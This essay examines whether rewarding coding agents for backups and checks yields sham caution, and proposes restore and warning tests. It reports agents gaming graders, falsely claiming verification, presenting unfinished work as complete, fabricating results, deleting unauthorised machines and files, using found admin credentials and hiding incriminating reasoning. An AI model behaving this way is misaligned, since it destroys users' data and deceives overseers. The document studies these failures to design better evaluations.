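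Even that holds only if the agent cannot tamper with the check. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known agent tests, including Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the results. A restore test would have the same flaw if it ran on the agent's machine and used programs the agent could replace.

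## What has been observed in trained agents?

In research on command-line agents, trained agents checked their own work almost every time, but the checks missed many errors, and the agents failed to repair about half of the errors that the checks exposed. The research measured how well the checks worked but did not test whether rewards caused the habit of checking. OpenAI has rewarded a model for protecting a user's data, specifically for leaving the user's edits in place rather than for making backups. Both cases are therefore only analogies for a reward that produces sham backups.

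### How ten agents checked their work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench2.1. The models were GPT-5.5, Opus-4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and six versions of Qwen, and each attempted every task three times. All ten used the same simple harness, whose standard prompt does not tell the agent to test or inspect its work, so any checks were the agent's own choice.

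A passed check is hard to interpret, because it can mean either that the solution is right or that the check missed an error. Luo and colleagues separated the two in three steps:

1. Three language models read each transcript and marked the point at which the agent first had a complete solution. They also recorded whether the agent then checked it and whether the first round of checks exposed an error.
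2. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment.
3. They ran the benchmark's official tests on the rebuilt solution, to learn whether it was right before the agent checked it.

The replay worked in 98% of cases. The labels from the first step are less certain. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, the three models' labels were right 77% to 87% of the time, and the final label was usually the majority choice.

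In one run, GLM-5.2 had to complete a proof that n + m = m + n in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The agent filled in the two missing parts and compiled the file, and Coq reported an error on line 13. That version also failed the official tests when replayed, so the agent's check had caught a real error. The agent changed one step, compiled the proof again and passed.

### What a passed check was worth

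Most runs went less smoothly than that one:

| Measure | Average of the ten models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent checks its complete solution | 99.53% | 98.1%, 100% |
| Checks expose an error, when the solution is wrong | 61.43% | 48.9%, 71.5% |
| Solution is wrong, when checks expose an error | 92.65% | 85.5%, 98.7% |
| Checks find no error, when the solution is right | 90.25% | 86.8%, 93.1% |
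| Solution is right, when checks find no error | 51.52% | 29.8%, 67.3% |
| Agent ends with a right solution, after checks expose a real error | 49.36% | 23.7%, 75.7% |

The agents' first complete solutions were right only 31.93% of the time. Out of 100 such solutions, the checks would find no error in about 29 of the 32 right ones and 26 of the 68 wrong ones. A passed check therefore raises the chance that a solution is right from about 32% to 52%, which is useful information but not enough to justify deleting the only original of a database.

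The low figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks as well as the quality of the checks. If 90% of first solutions had been correct, about 95% of those that passed equally good checks would have been correct.

Luo and colleagues defined a check broadly, as any command that gathered evidence about at least one requirement of the task, even if it only confirmed that a file existed. An empty backup can pass that kind of check. The researchers did not count an agent's unsupported statement that its work looked correct.

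They also counted an error as exposed if it was visible in the output, even if the agent did not notice it at first. Some unrepaired errors may therefore resemble cases where a dry run lists the wrong files and the agent deletes them anyway. But the repair rate does not distinguish an agent that ignored an error from one that tried to fix it and failed.

The detection rate covers only the first round of checks, so it understates what the agents eventually found. GPT-5.5's first solutions were wrong 50.8% of the time. Its first checks exposed 49.6% of those errors, and it repaired 75.5% of the exposed ones. Those repairs alone would raise its accuracy by about 19 percentage points. Its accuracy rose by 29.5 points, from 49.2% to 78.7%, so it must have fixed other errors later. Across all ten models, average accuracy rose from 31.9% for first solutions to 57.3% for final ones.

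More capable models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's first checks exposed 49.6% of its errors, compared with 69.8% for the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B. This is probably because each model is checking for its own mistakes, and a capable model's remaining mistakes are harder to find. A developer who ranked agents by this rate could conclude that the weaker agent was more careful.

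### Why the habit does not prove a reward caused it

Agents routinely check their work, but the checks often miss errors. Every model checked at least 98% of its complete solutions, yet the chance that a passed solution was right ranged from 30% to 67%. A grader that gave a point for checking would have given it to almost every agent, whether or not the check was useful.

But Luo and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without such a point. Rewarding only final results could also produce the habit, because finding and repairing errors helps agents finish tasks. Yi and Song trained a controller on final scores, and it learned to check in this way. The agents' checks helped them on average, so the checks as a whole were not performative caution, although some individual checks may have been.

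Training can also teach agents more about checking their solutions than about making backups, because the official tests can expose a bug the agent missed but seldom a bad backup. Agents may therefore be worse at making reliable backups than at checking solutions, even if they do both equally often.

### Teaching agents to check better

Luo and colleagues tried to improve the checks by having a stronger model demonstrate them. A smaller student model worked on a task until it had a complete solution. The teacher model, GLM-5.2, then took over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any defect and check again. The researchers kept the run only if the final result passed the official tests. They then removed the instructions from the transcript and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part.

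They call this method Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the student trains on the teacher's checks of the kinds of solution that the student produces. In ordinary distillation, the teacher does the whole task, so the student trains only on the teacher's checks of the teacher's own work.

The comparison between the two methods used the same tasks and about 7,500 training examples for each student. These were the success rates on TerminalBench2.1:

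| Student | Before training | Ordinary distillation | Distilling checks and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

Ordinary distillation also made all three students worse at the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, which were not part of the training. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 62.0% to 36.1%. With the new method, the same model fell only to 59.8%, and the two larger students improved by 2.2 and 4.3 points.

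Better checking accounts for only part of these gains. On average across the three students, first solutions became 5.5 points more accurate, while the improvement from first to final solution grew by 7.2 points. Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to check and repair may also affect how a model approaches the problem from the start.

On tasks that every version of a student could solve, the new method reduced the number of commands the students ran by 1.5% to 17.1%, although they wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text. Counting checks would therefore have been a poor way to measure the students' improvement.

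Another experiment with Qwen3.5-9B varied which model wrote the first solutions. The student scored 33.3% when it had written them itself and 29.2% when the teacher had. This supports the idea of learning from one's own mistakes, but the gap is small given that scores varied by a few points across the three test runs.

If the student's solution is already right, a run in which the teacher checks it only superficially will still pass the official tests, and the method will add that run to the training data. This does little harm for most tasks, because the teacher usually checks competently. It would matter more for backups, because tests of the final state would accept almost every sham backup. A developer who wanted to teach backups this way would have to select runs by whether the backup could be restored.

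### OpenAI's reward for leaving edits alone

OpenAI's case is closer to backups in one respect, because the company rewarded an agent for protecting data and has described the reward. It had noticed that its Codex models, which write and run code, were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files during their work. Its examples of dangerous commands include this one:

```
git reset --hard
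```

The command returns the project's tracked files to their last committed version, discarding any edits the user hasn't committed.

When OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, which it released in February 2026, it had a second model play a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex command-line tool telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

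This reward depends on what happens to the user's work, so precautions that protect nothing do not earn it. An agent could still earn it by doing nothing, since an agent that changes no files cannot revert any. Developers therefore also need to measure whether the agent finishes the task.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does so for a later family of models, of which Sol is the most capable and Terra and Luna are cheaper. The test deliberately places a user's changes and data where the agent might overwrite them:

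| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If both scores count the same runs, Sol kept the user's data safe but failed the task in 39% of runs. It may have failed because the tasks were hard, so these failures don't show that it was holding back to protect the data. But anyone who saw only the safety score would think much better of the agent than its work deserved.

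OpenAI describes Sol's avoidance score as slightly below GPT-5.5's. The difference looks larger in the failure rate, which rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%. Part of the change may come from the prompts. OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautionary instructions, and trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting data even without them. If GPT-5.5's score relied on those instructions, the comparison does not show how much the training helped or hurt.

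The company also trains its models to ask the user before certain actions. In tests of computer use, Sol scored 0.98 on confirming financial transactions, 0.99 on confirming high-stakes messages and 0.93 on confirmations in general. The scores measure how well the agent follows a policy about asking, but preventing harm also depends on the user noticing mistakes before approving an action.

Another of OpenAI's tests checks whether an agent avoids a task by asking for confirmation it does not need. This resembles taking a snapshot before a harmless action. OpenAI used the test to find out whether another model could detect the behaviour by reading the agent's reasoning, so it provides little evidence of how common the behaviour is.

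### The files deleted in July 2026

OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 scores on July 9, 2026. Within days, users reported that the model had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes complaints from three developers. One of them, Joey Kudish, said the model had finished his task correctly and then started a cleanup.

On July 16, Willison published Sottiaux's explanation that the model had deleted the home directory by mistake while trying to set up a temporary one. The statement does not include the commands, but an invented pair shows how such a mistake can happen:

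```
HOME=$(mktemp -d) ./run-tests
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

The first line creates a temporary directory and uses it as the home directory while the tests run. The second line is meant to delete that directory. But the new home directory setting applies only to the first line, so the second deletes the user's real home directory.

Programmers often use a temporary home directory to keep tests away from their real files, so the agent may have been taking a sensible precaution when it made the mistake. A grader that checked for a temporary directory would have given the agent credit.

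Sottiaux also said that many of the affected users had not turned on OpenAI's automatic review, which checks for such high-risk actions and rejects them. Slashdot quotes his plans to update the model's instructions, guide more users toward safer permission settings and add safeguards to the harness. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reported that a post-mortem would follow within days.

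Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by August, OpenAI had changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion before carrying it out and had closed a way for users to turn on full access by accident. It is a short news summary that relies on The Decoder and does not mention the post-mortem. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an unsigned summary, adds that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to discourage destructive behaviour. It gives no details of the reward and is weak evidence that the training took place.

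### What the avoidance score predicted

The avoidance score was a poor guide to these deletions because it measured a different kind of mistake. In the test, an agent has to work around a user's changes without overwriting them, but in July the agent misjudged which directory it was deleting.

The test contains obstacles that most tasks do not, so a score of 0.83 does not mean that 17% of users will lose data. OpenAI said it had investigated "a handful of reports", but nobody can calculate a rate from that, or tell whether it was higher than for GPT-5.5, without knowing how many people ran the model with full access.

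Similar complaints predate GPT-5.6. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user says they asked Codex with GPT-5.4 to remove unnecessary files from a project folder, but that it began deleting the whole drive and destroyed 700 GB of data. The report is unconfirmed, but it suggests that the small fall in the avoidance score was not the main cause of such losses.

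OpenAI got a better warning from another test. It took partly completed coding sessions from its own staff and had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue from the same points, while a third model simulated the computer system's responses. A monitor then rated each continuation for misaligned behaviour. Sol reached the second-highest severity level more often than GPT-5.5. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model in practice, although such actions remained rare.

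In one of those real cases, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a larger one). Sol could not find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be lost. A request for confirmation would have protected the data if it had named the machines Sol was about to delete.

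The simulation gave a clearer warning than the avoidance test, probably because it used ordinary work and covered many kinds of harmful action. But it did not predict the specific mistake with the home directory. The monitor also rated the model's actions in a simulated system. When OpenAI asked a model to tell real sessions from simulated ones, it picked the simulated one as real 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they were indistinguishable.

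The next generation did better on both kinds of test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. In simulated browsing and office work, it was also significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the data used in early training to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to any one reward.

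OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that the model may recognise when it is being tested. A LessWrong review, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, objects more strongly to drawing conclusions about alignment from flags on everyday simulated tasks. This is a serious objection to a broad claim that the model is well aligned, but it has less force against the narrower claim that Astra deletes data less often during ordinary coding, because the simulation contained ordinary coding.

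In another complaint about the GPT-6 family, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger blames GPT-6 Sol, a different model from Astra, for losses of more than $10,000. This too is one user's unconfirmed account.

### When an agent says it has verified something

The OpenAI example closest to performative caution is a false claim of verification. According to a summary by the company's monitor, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. When someone challenged the claim, Sol found that its script had assigned the known answer instead of computing it from the integral.

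A check like that cannot fail. An agent could make the same kind of mistake with the invented shop's backup:

```
cp shop.dump copy.dump
cmp shop.dump copy.dump
```

The second command compares the two files and exits with 0 if they are identical. They will normally be identical even if `shop.dump` is empty, because one is a copy of the other. The agent could truthfully report that the files matched, but it would have learned nothing about whether the shop could restore its database.

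The equation case is hard to explain as a lack of skill, because the monitor classified the model's claim as knowingly false. The monitor is a language model interpreting another model's reasoning, so it could be wrong. Even if it is right, the case does not show whether training had rewarded claims of verification.

This evidence also does not show that such claims are becoming more common. In a simulation based on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that Sol was about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to misrepresent whether it had completed its work. But in coding sessions inside the company, OpenAI saw Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. It suspects this is partly because Sol is more persistent, and says that instructions emphasising persistence can make the problem worse.

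An agent's final message can also contradict its reasoning. OpenAI tested what Sol did when its tools failed or its task was impossible. In the cases that a monitor missed, Sol acknowledged in its reasoning that the tools were unavailable and sometimes planned to say so, but its final message could still present unverified work as complete. GPT-5.5 more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though the work had succeeded, which made the problem easier to detect.

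An agent making a backup could likewise note in its reasoning that the dump had failed, then tell the shop that its data was safe. A grader that read only the final message would give credit for the backup, while one that read only the reasoning might conclude that the agent intended to admit the failure.

### Lack of skill, imitation or reward?

Lack of skill is the best explanation for most of the failures. The ten agents differed little in how often they checked but greatly in how often they repaired an exposed error, from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. Models that repaired more errors also finished many more tasks, though the correlation of 0.98 is somewhat inflated because each repaired error counts as a finished task. The deleted home directories also look like mistakes, as Sottiaux said, and so does the loss at PocketOS, where the agent misused a powerful token.

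Skill does not explain why agents check so often. They could have picked up the habit by imitating people who write software, who routinely run tests and inspect their files. Luo and colleagues showed that imitation can make checks more effective without a reward for checking. But they improved checking in three existing models, so their results do not show where those models first learned to check.

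Rewarding finished tasks probably strengthens the habit of checking, because agents that find their errors finish more tasks. Rewarding the appearance of checking should also make agents keep checking where it has no effect on the result. Luo and colleagues' averages do not show that pattern. A researcher could look for it by identifying tasks on which checking never helps and comparing how often agents check on those tasks before and after training.

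OpenAI's reward for leaving users' edits alone is the only one of these whose target is public. OpenAI added the cautionary instructions at the same time as the reward, and has not published a comparison with the same model trained without the reward. The reward may have protected many users' edits, but the published scores do not show how many.

The reasoning that a model writes before it acts could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the model, and "oversight gaming" for cases where the model then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to measure. An agent that reasoned that the grader only checked for a dump command, and then made an empty backup, would be a clear example of oversight gaming.

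An agent can learn to make empty backups without ever reasoning about a grader, so the reward could still be the cause even if the agent's reasoning never mentions one. The absence of such reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

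## How can real recoverability be tested?

An evaluator can test whether a backup works by letting the agent finish its task, destroying the original data and trying to restore it from whatever the agent left. A dry run leaves nothing to restore, so the evaluator has to check whether the agent changes what it does when the preview shows a problem. The evaluator can detect snapshots taken out of habit by setting the same task on disposable data and on irreplaceable data, then comparing how often the agent takes precautions.

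Researchers have seldom measured recovery. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works addressed rollback, and that none reported how often recovery succeeded, how much data was lost or what the recovery cost. Newer experiments do attempt recovery, but some use the database's own safeguards or operators' backups, and others test recovery from faults that researchers inserted. Their results therefore apply to agents' own backups only by analogy.

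### The restore test

For the invented shop's deletion of idle accounts, a restore test could have five steps:

1. Build a disposable copy of the shop's systems, and record the contents of every table, the user accounts and their permissions.
2. Give the agent the task without mentioning the test, and wait until it has finished, including any cleanup.
3. Stage one loss, such as wiping the database's disk, running a bad edit, or deleting everything that the agent's credentials can delete.
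4. Restore the data on a clean machine, using only what the agent left, and time the work.
5. Compare the result with the record from the first step, and the time with the longest outage the shop can accept.

If the agent left a PostgreSQL dump, the fourth step might use these commands:

```
createdb shop_restored
pg_restore --exit-on-error --dbname=shop_restored shop.dump
```

`pg_dump` doesn't copy the server's user accounts, so on a clean machine this restore stops with an error if the account that owned the tables doesn't exist. An evaluator who restored the dump on the original server would miss the problem.

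In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) report the closest published experiment. They gave small open models tasks on nine database systems, marked every 50th production record as protected, and compared each database before and after the agent's work. They counted only the losses that remained after an attempt at recovery. On Cassandra, agents destroyed protected rows in 62 of 432 trials, but automatic snapshots restored them all. On ClickHouse, agents destroyed protected rows in 68 trials, and at least 17 of those losses were permanent.

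Whether a restore succeeds can depend on how soon it is attempted. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default, and Kaya and colleagues tried to recover one within seconds of the drop. An evaluator should wait about as long as the shop would take to notice the loss.

A recovery test needs to compare permissions as well as table data. In a part of the experiment with no agent, a script made mistakes on four systems and then restored the operator's backup. The restore recovered every protected row, but on MySQL and MariaDB it left in place an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, which a comparison of the tables alone would have missed.

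The experiment also shows why the evaluator should wait until after the cleanup to test recovery. Of the 392 trials with a permanent loss under default settings, 215 involved only the loss of a backup copy of the orders table, which was stored beside the original. Most of those agents had instructions to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The others were trying to free disk space.

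A restore can also bring back the old data but destroy newer work. In *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent edited one paragraph of a file, and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later change in all four test files, while merging the versions kept it. Restoring a full dump of the shop's data after a bad edit would likewise erase any orders placed since the backup. The evaluator can add a few orders between the backup and the restore and check that they survive.

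Even if the contents match, the shop may still be unable to operate. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, and judges a recovered state partly by whether the original task can continue from it. For the shop, an equivalent check would be to place a test order in the restored system.

### Testing the evaluator

The agent's own account should not count as evidence. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would carry out dangerous instructions on a real operating system. In 8% to 10% of cases, what the agents said did not match what happened on the system.

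The evaluator's commands can fail too. LITMUS uses language models to inspect the system and to reset it before and after each case. Human reviewers of 351 cases found that inspection commands had failed in 1.42% and reset commands in 2.85%. If 2.85% of restores failed because of the test rather than the backup, an agent with perfect backups would show at least one failure in about 58% of tests with 30 restores. The reviewers checked the resets without comparing the whole system with its earlier state, so they could have missed incomplete ones.

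An evaluator can catch some of these faults by running the test on a backup known to be good, which should pass, and on an empty file, which should fail. Before their experiment, Kaya and colleagues checked their comparison program by deliberately damaging each database and confirming that the program detected the damage.

### The inserted-warning test

Suppose the shop asks an agent to make its website folder match a new version, and the agent previews the command first. The evaluator can then do the following:

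1. Save the agent's conversation and the state of the files just before the preview runs.
2. Continue from that point twice. In one continuation, the preview lists only outdated files. In the other, it also lists this year's invoices.
3. Record whether the agent deletes the files, stops, or changes its plan.
4. Subtract the rate of stopping or changing the plan after ordinary previews from the rate after warnings.

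In the second continuation, the folder should actually contain the invoices. If the evaluator only edited the preview's output, a careful agent might check the folder, find no invoices and rightly carry on, and the test would score it as careless.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) uses paired continuations of this kind to study attempts at recovery. Both continuations start from the same state, with the same history, model and settings, so any difference in outcome is due to the recovery step. The method subtracts cases where recovery turns a success into a failure. An agent that stops after a harmless preview does similar harm, so the fourth step subtracts those cases too.

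Some differences will still be due to chance. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) compared two runs of an unchanged agent on 20 tasks, and the runs' agreement score was 0.95 instead of 1. Running a few pairs with two ordinary previews would show how often the shop's agent acts differently by chance.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, made a similar change to the records that agents looked up before acting, for example before issuing a refund, and tested three combinations of model and harness. When they altered one field in 22 cases so that the action was no longer allowed, the share of trials in which agents acted fell by 54.5 to 70 percentage points. When they made a decisive record unavailable in 43 cases, it fell by only 37 to 45 points, and agents still acted in about half of those trials.

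The results suggest testing a third continuation, in which the preview fails or returns nothing. An agent that heeds a clear warning might still go ahead when it has no information. A general instruction that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect in the experiment.

Asking the agent whether a deletion would be safe is no substitute for this test. Lin and colleagues gave three agent configurations the same cases in two forms. The agents were right at least 95% of the time when they only had to judge a proposed action, but succeeded at most 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act.

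### The matched-stakes test

The evaluator gives the agent the same command to run on two databases of the same size and structure. According to a file in one project, a script rebuilds the database every night. According to a file in the other, the database holds the only copy of the shop's customer records. The evaluator compares how often the agent makes a backup or asks for confirmation in each case.

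*SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, starts from the same idea. It notes that resetting a database can be routine in development but catastrophic in production, and that few benchmarks check whether models adjust to the setting.

Equal rates show that the agent's precautions did not depend on what was at stake. The precautions may still be useful, since a uniform habit can protect data with little effort. The evaluator should also check whether the agent read the file. An agent that never learned which database it was using may have been careless about looking, not indifferent to the stakes. In 23 of the 57 trials with losses on Valkey, one of the systems that Kaya and colleagues tested, a command meant for the staging data emptied the production data.

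Earlier tasks can distort the comparison. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes an agent that asked before deleting a small file from a developer's machine and was told to just do it. The agent saved a note that this user preferred action over confirmation "even for irreversible actions". When a later task was to remove a step that protected access to stored data, an agent without such a note behaved unsafely in none of ten runs. The evaluator should clear the agent's memory between trials, or run the test both with and without that memory.

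### A scorecard for two invented agents

Suppose an evaluator runs all three tests on two hypothetical agents, A and B. Each agent does 60 tasks in the restore test and 30 trials in each condition of the other two tests.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a backup | 54 of 60 (90%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Backup restores completely and in time | 51 of 54 (94%) | 18 of 54 (33%) |
| Data recoverable, out of all tasks | 51 of 60 (85%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
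| Data recoverable and task finished | 46 of 60 (77%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Stops or changes plan after a warning | 26 of 30 (87%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Stops or changes plan after an ordinary preview | 2 of 30 (7%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| Takes precautions with irreplaceable data | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Takes precautions with disposable data | 6 of 30 (20%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

A grader that looked for backup commands would score the agents equally, but the shop could recover its data almost three times as often with agent A. Like OpenAI's combined score, the row that includes finished tasks gives no credit to an agent that keeps data safe by not doing the work.

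Warnings made agent A change course 80 percentage points more often, and agent B only 3 points more often. Agent B also took precautions just as often with disposable data as with important data. This matters mainly because two thirds of its backups did not work.

The scorecard does not show why agent B's backups fail. The agent may lack the skill to make good ones, or its training may have rewarded bad ones.

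### How many restores are enough

Even a perfect score on a small test leaves a lot of doubt. If each restore independently fails with probability p, the chance that n restores all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a true failure rate of 10%, 30 restores in a row would succeed 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the time. Evaluators usually rule out a failure rate only if it would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Thirty restores without a failure therefore still allow a true failure rate of about 10%:

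| Restores without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Agent A had three failures in 54 restores, so its true failure rate could be as high as about 14%.

The calculation assumes that the restores are independent, and repeats of the same task usually aren't. Kaya and colleagues ran 432 trials per database in each main condition, from 12 tasks in three wordings, with four models and three random seeds. A new seed gave the same result 94% to 96% of the time, and results were almost the same across wordings. They estimate that each database had about a dozen independent units. If an evaluator's 30 restores were ten repeats of three tasks, the effective number could be close to three, and three successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%.

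Small effects take more trials to detect. Agent B's response to warnings was 3 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. In the earlier folder-deletion example, a dry run was worth doing if the agent heeded more than about 4.4% of warnings. Thirty trials per condition are therefore too few to tell whether agent B's dry runs are worthwhile. Narrowing the margin to 4.4 points would take about 410 trials per condition.

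### Labels that predict reversibility

Restore tests are expensive, so some developers classify actions in advance by whether someone could undo them. Waghmare and Sufi use five classes:

| Class | What recovery requires | Invented example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | Nothing | Reading a table |
| R1: restorable | Writing back the recorded earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
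| R2: compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a known, limited cost | Cancelling a supplier's order for a fixed fee |
| R3: hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Locking an employee out of an account |
| R4: irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending the customer list to an outsider |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if that state is fully recorded, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Under the suggested policy, an agent can take R0 and R1 actions on its own, but for R2 actions it must ask first or have a budget approved in advance. A saved copy can therefore move an action into a class that needs no approval.

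This gives an agent another way to benefit from a sham backup. The classifier requires confirmation that the copy was made, but Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that it can't prove the copy is complete. If the confirmation checked only that a file existed, an agent could create an empty file and be allowed to delete the original.

Their experiments also show that a label can be wrong. The draft register listed a Git commit, which records a version of a project, as R1. But when a merge of two versions was in progress, the documented undo lost the markers that tracked the merge. Sufi's ratings of 148 tools matched the register for only 75. An AI proposed most of Sufi's ratings, and Sufi approved them in batches. One assisted reviewer can't establish which ratings are right, but the disagreement is a good reason to test important labels.

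*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo what the agent proposes. Each undo step gets a score from 0 to 1, and the sequence gets the lowest of these scores. A sequence with scores of 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855, which passes the threshold of 0.80. Adding a step that cannot be undone lowers the score to 0, and POLAR blocks the action.

POLAR never runs the undo sequence, which Kang and colleagues describe as a hypothesis, not proof that recovery will succeed. If POLAR's rules listed "restore from dump" as the inverse of "delete accounts", a good dump and an empty one could get the same score.

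Blocking such actions raised the agents' task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. On one airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change did as well as the full system, gaining 0.087 compared with the full system's 0.080. The benefit may therefore come from making the agent refuse more often. The task scores also do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Benchmarks that test recovery from errors

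Some newer benchmarks do have agents carry out a recovery. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with a fault. In the main study, the fault was a lost confirmation after the agent's action had succeeded. Agents finished 84% of normal runs. On tasks they could finish normally, they succeeded in 47% of runs with the fault. Agents that only retried the action repeated an outside effect, such as a payment, in 53% of trials.

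The paired design separates skill at the task from skill at recovery. An evaluator could use it to separate skill at deleting accounts from skill at making backups. But the agents in UndoBench had to deal with a fault, not restore lost data from a copy.

*SecondChance* (2026) scores an agent separately on correcting an error, protecting other data and reporting the outcome accurately. It also looks for the last moment at which the error could still be undone. To identify that moment exactly, it requires a working route to recovery just before an action and proof that none exists just after. For the shop, this could show whether the agent made its backup before that moment had passed.

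### Losses that no restore can reverse

Restoring a database doesn't undo an email or a payment, so a restore test can't measure protection against a mistaken one. If an agent emails a shop's customer list to a stranger, the stranger still has the list even after the shop restores its database perfectly. Restoring can even add to the harm, because if it erases the record of a refund, the agent may send the refund again. For such actions, the evaluator has to test what the agent does before it acts, for example by adding an outsider's address to the preview of recipients and checking whether the agent stops.

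The test also covers only the losses the evaluator stages. Thirty good restores after a disk failure are little evidence of what happens if the agent deletes its own backups. The list of threats should include credentials the agent could find as well as those it has been given. Kaya and colleagues left an administrator's password in a database table. In their main experiment, agents with restricted permissions encountered it in 106 trials and used it in 24.

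An agent may also behave better if it recognises a test. The restore test is harder to recognise because the destruction comes after the agent has finished, and until then the work can look like any other task. The agent can see the inserted warning and the explanatory files, which could seem staged. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has agents continue from existing transcripts and scores the results for realism as well as behaviour. An evaluator could do the same and check whether precautions become less frequent in the most realistic trials. Agents trained repeatedly on restore tests might still learn to recognise the kind of system where these tests occur, so some tests should use systems that were not part of training.

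## What can replace a reward for precautionary steps?

The most direct alternative to rewarding an agent for making backups is to delete the data during training and reward the agent if its backup restores it. Developers can also limit the reward for a precaution, subtract reward for each check, or have the harness take snapshots so that the agent gets no reward for them. Each option removes one reason to fake caution but gives the agent something else to exploit. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on sham backups. In the closest experiment, a coding agent learned to make empty checks when a language model judged its steps.

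### Paying for restored data

Developers can use a restore test to score training attempts as well as to evaluate a finished agent. After an attempt, the training software stages a data loss and tries to restore the data from the agent's backup. The agent earns full marks only if it finished the task and the restore worked, so a sham backup loses points whenever the software stages a loss.

In the shop's case, a genuine backup earned more than a sham only if over 4.4% of attempts lost data. A developer who stages losses can choose how often they happen. Real losses are much rarer but do much more harm. If one deletion in 1,000 goes wrong and does harm equal to the value of 500 routine tasks, the average harm is 0.001 × 500 = 0.5 tasks per deletion. Staging a loss in half of all attempts, with a penalty worth one task, gives the same average. Staging losses more often at that penalty would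 teach the agent to put more effort into backups than the real risk justifies.

The training method can increase how often the developer must stage losses. Suppose the developer uses GRPO, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, and stages each loss for a whole group of eight attempts. If half the backups are shams, training favours the shams in a group without a loss about as strongly as it favours the genuine backups in a group with one. The developer must then stage losses in just over half of the groups. Testing every attempt or dropping the division avoids the problem.

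If an attempt lasts ten minutes and a restore takes another four, testing every attempt adds 40% to the running time, and testing a quarter of them adds 10%. The destruction comes after the agent has finished, so the agent can't make good backups only on the attempts that will be tested.

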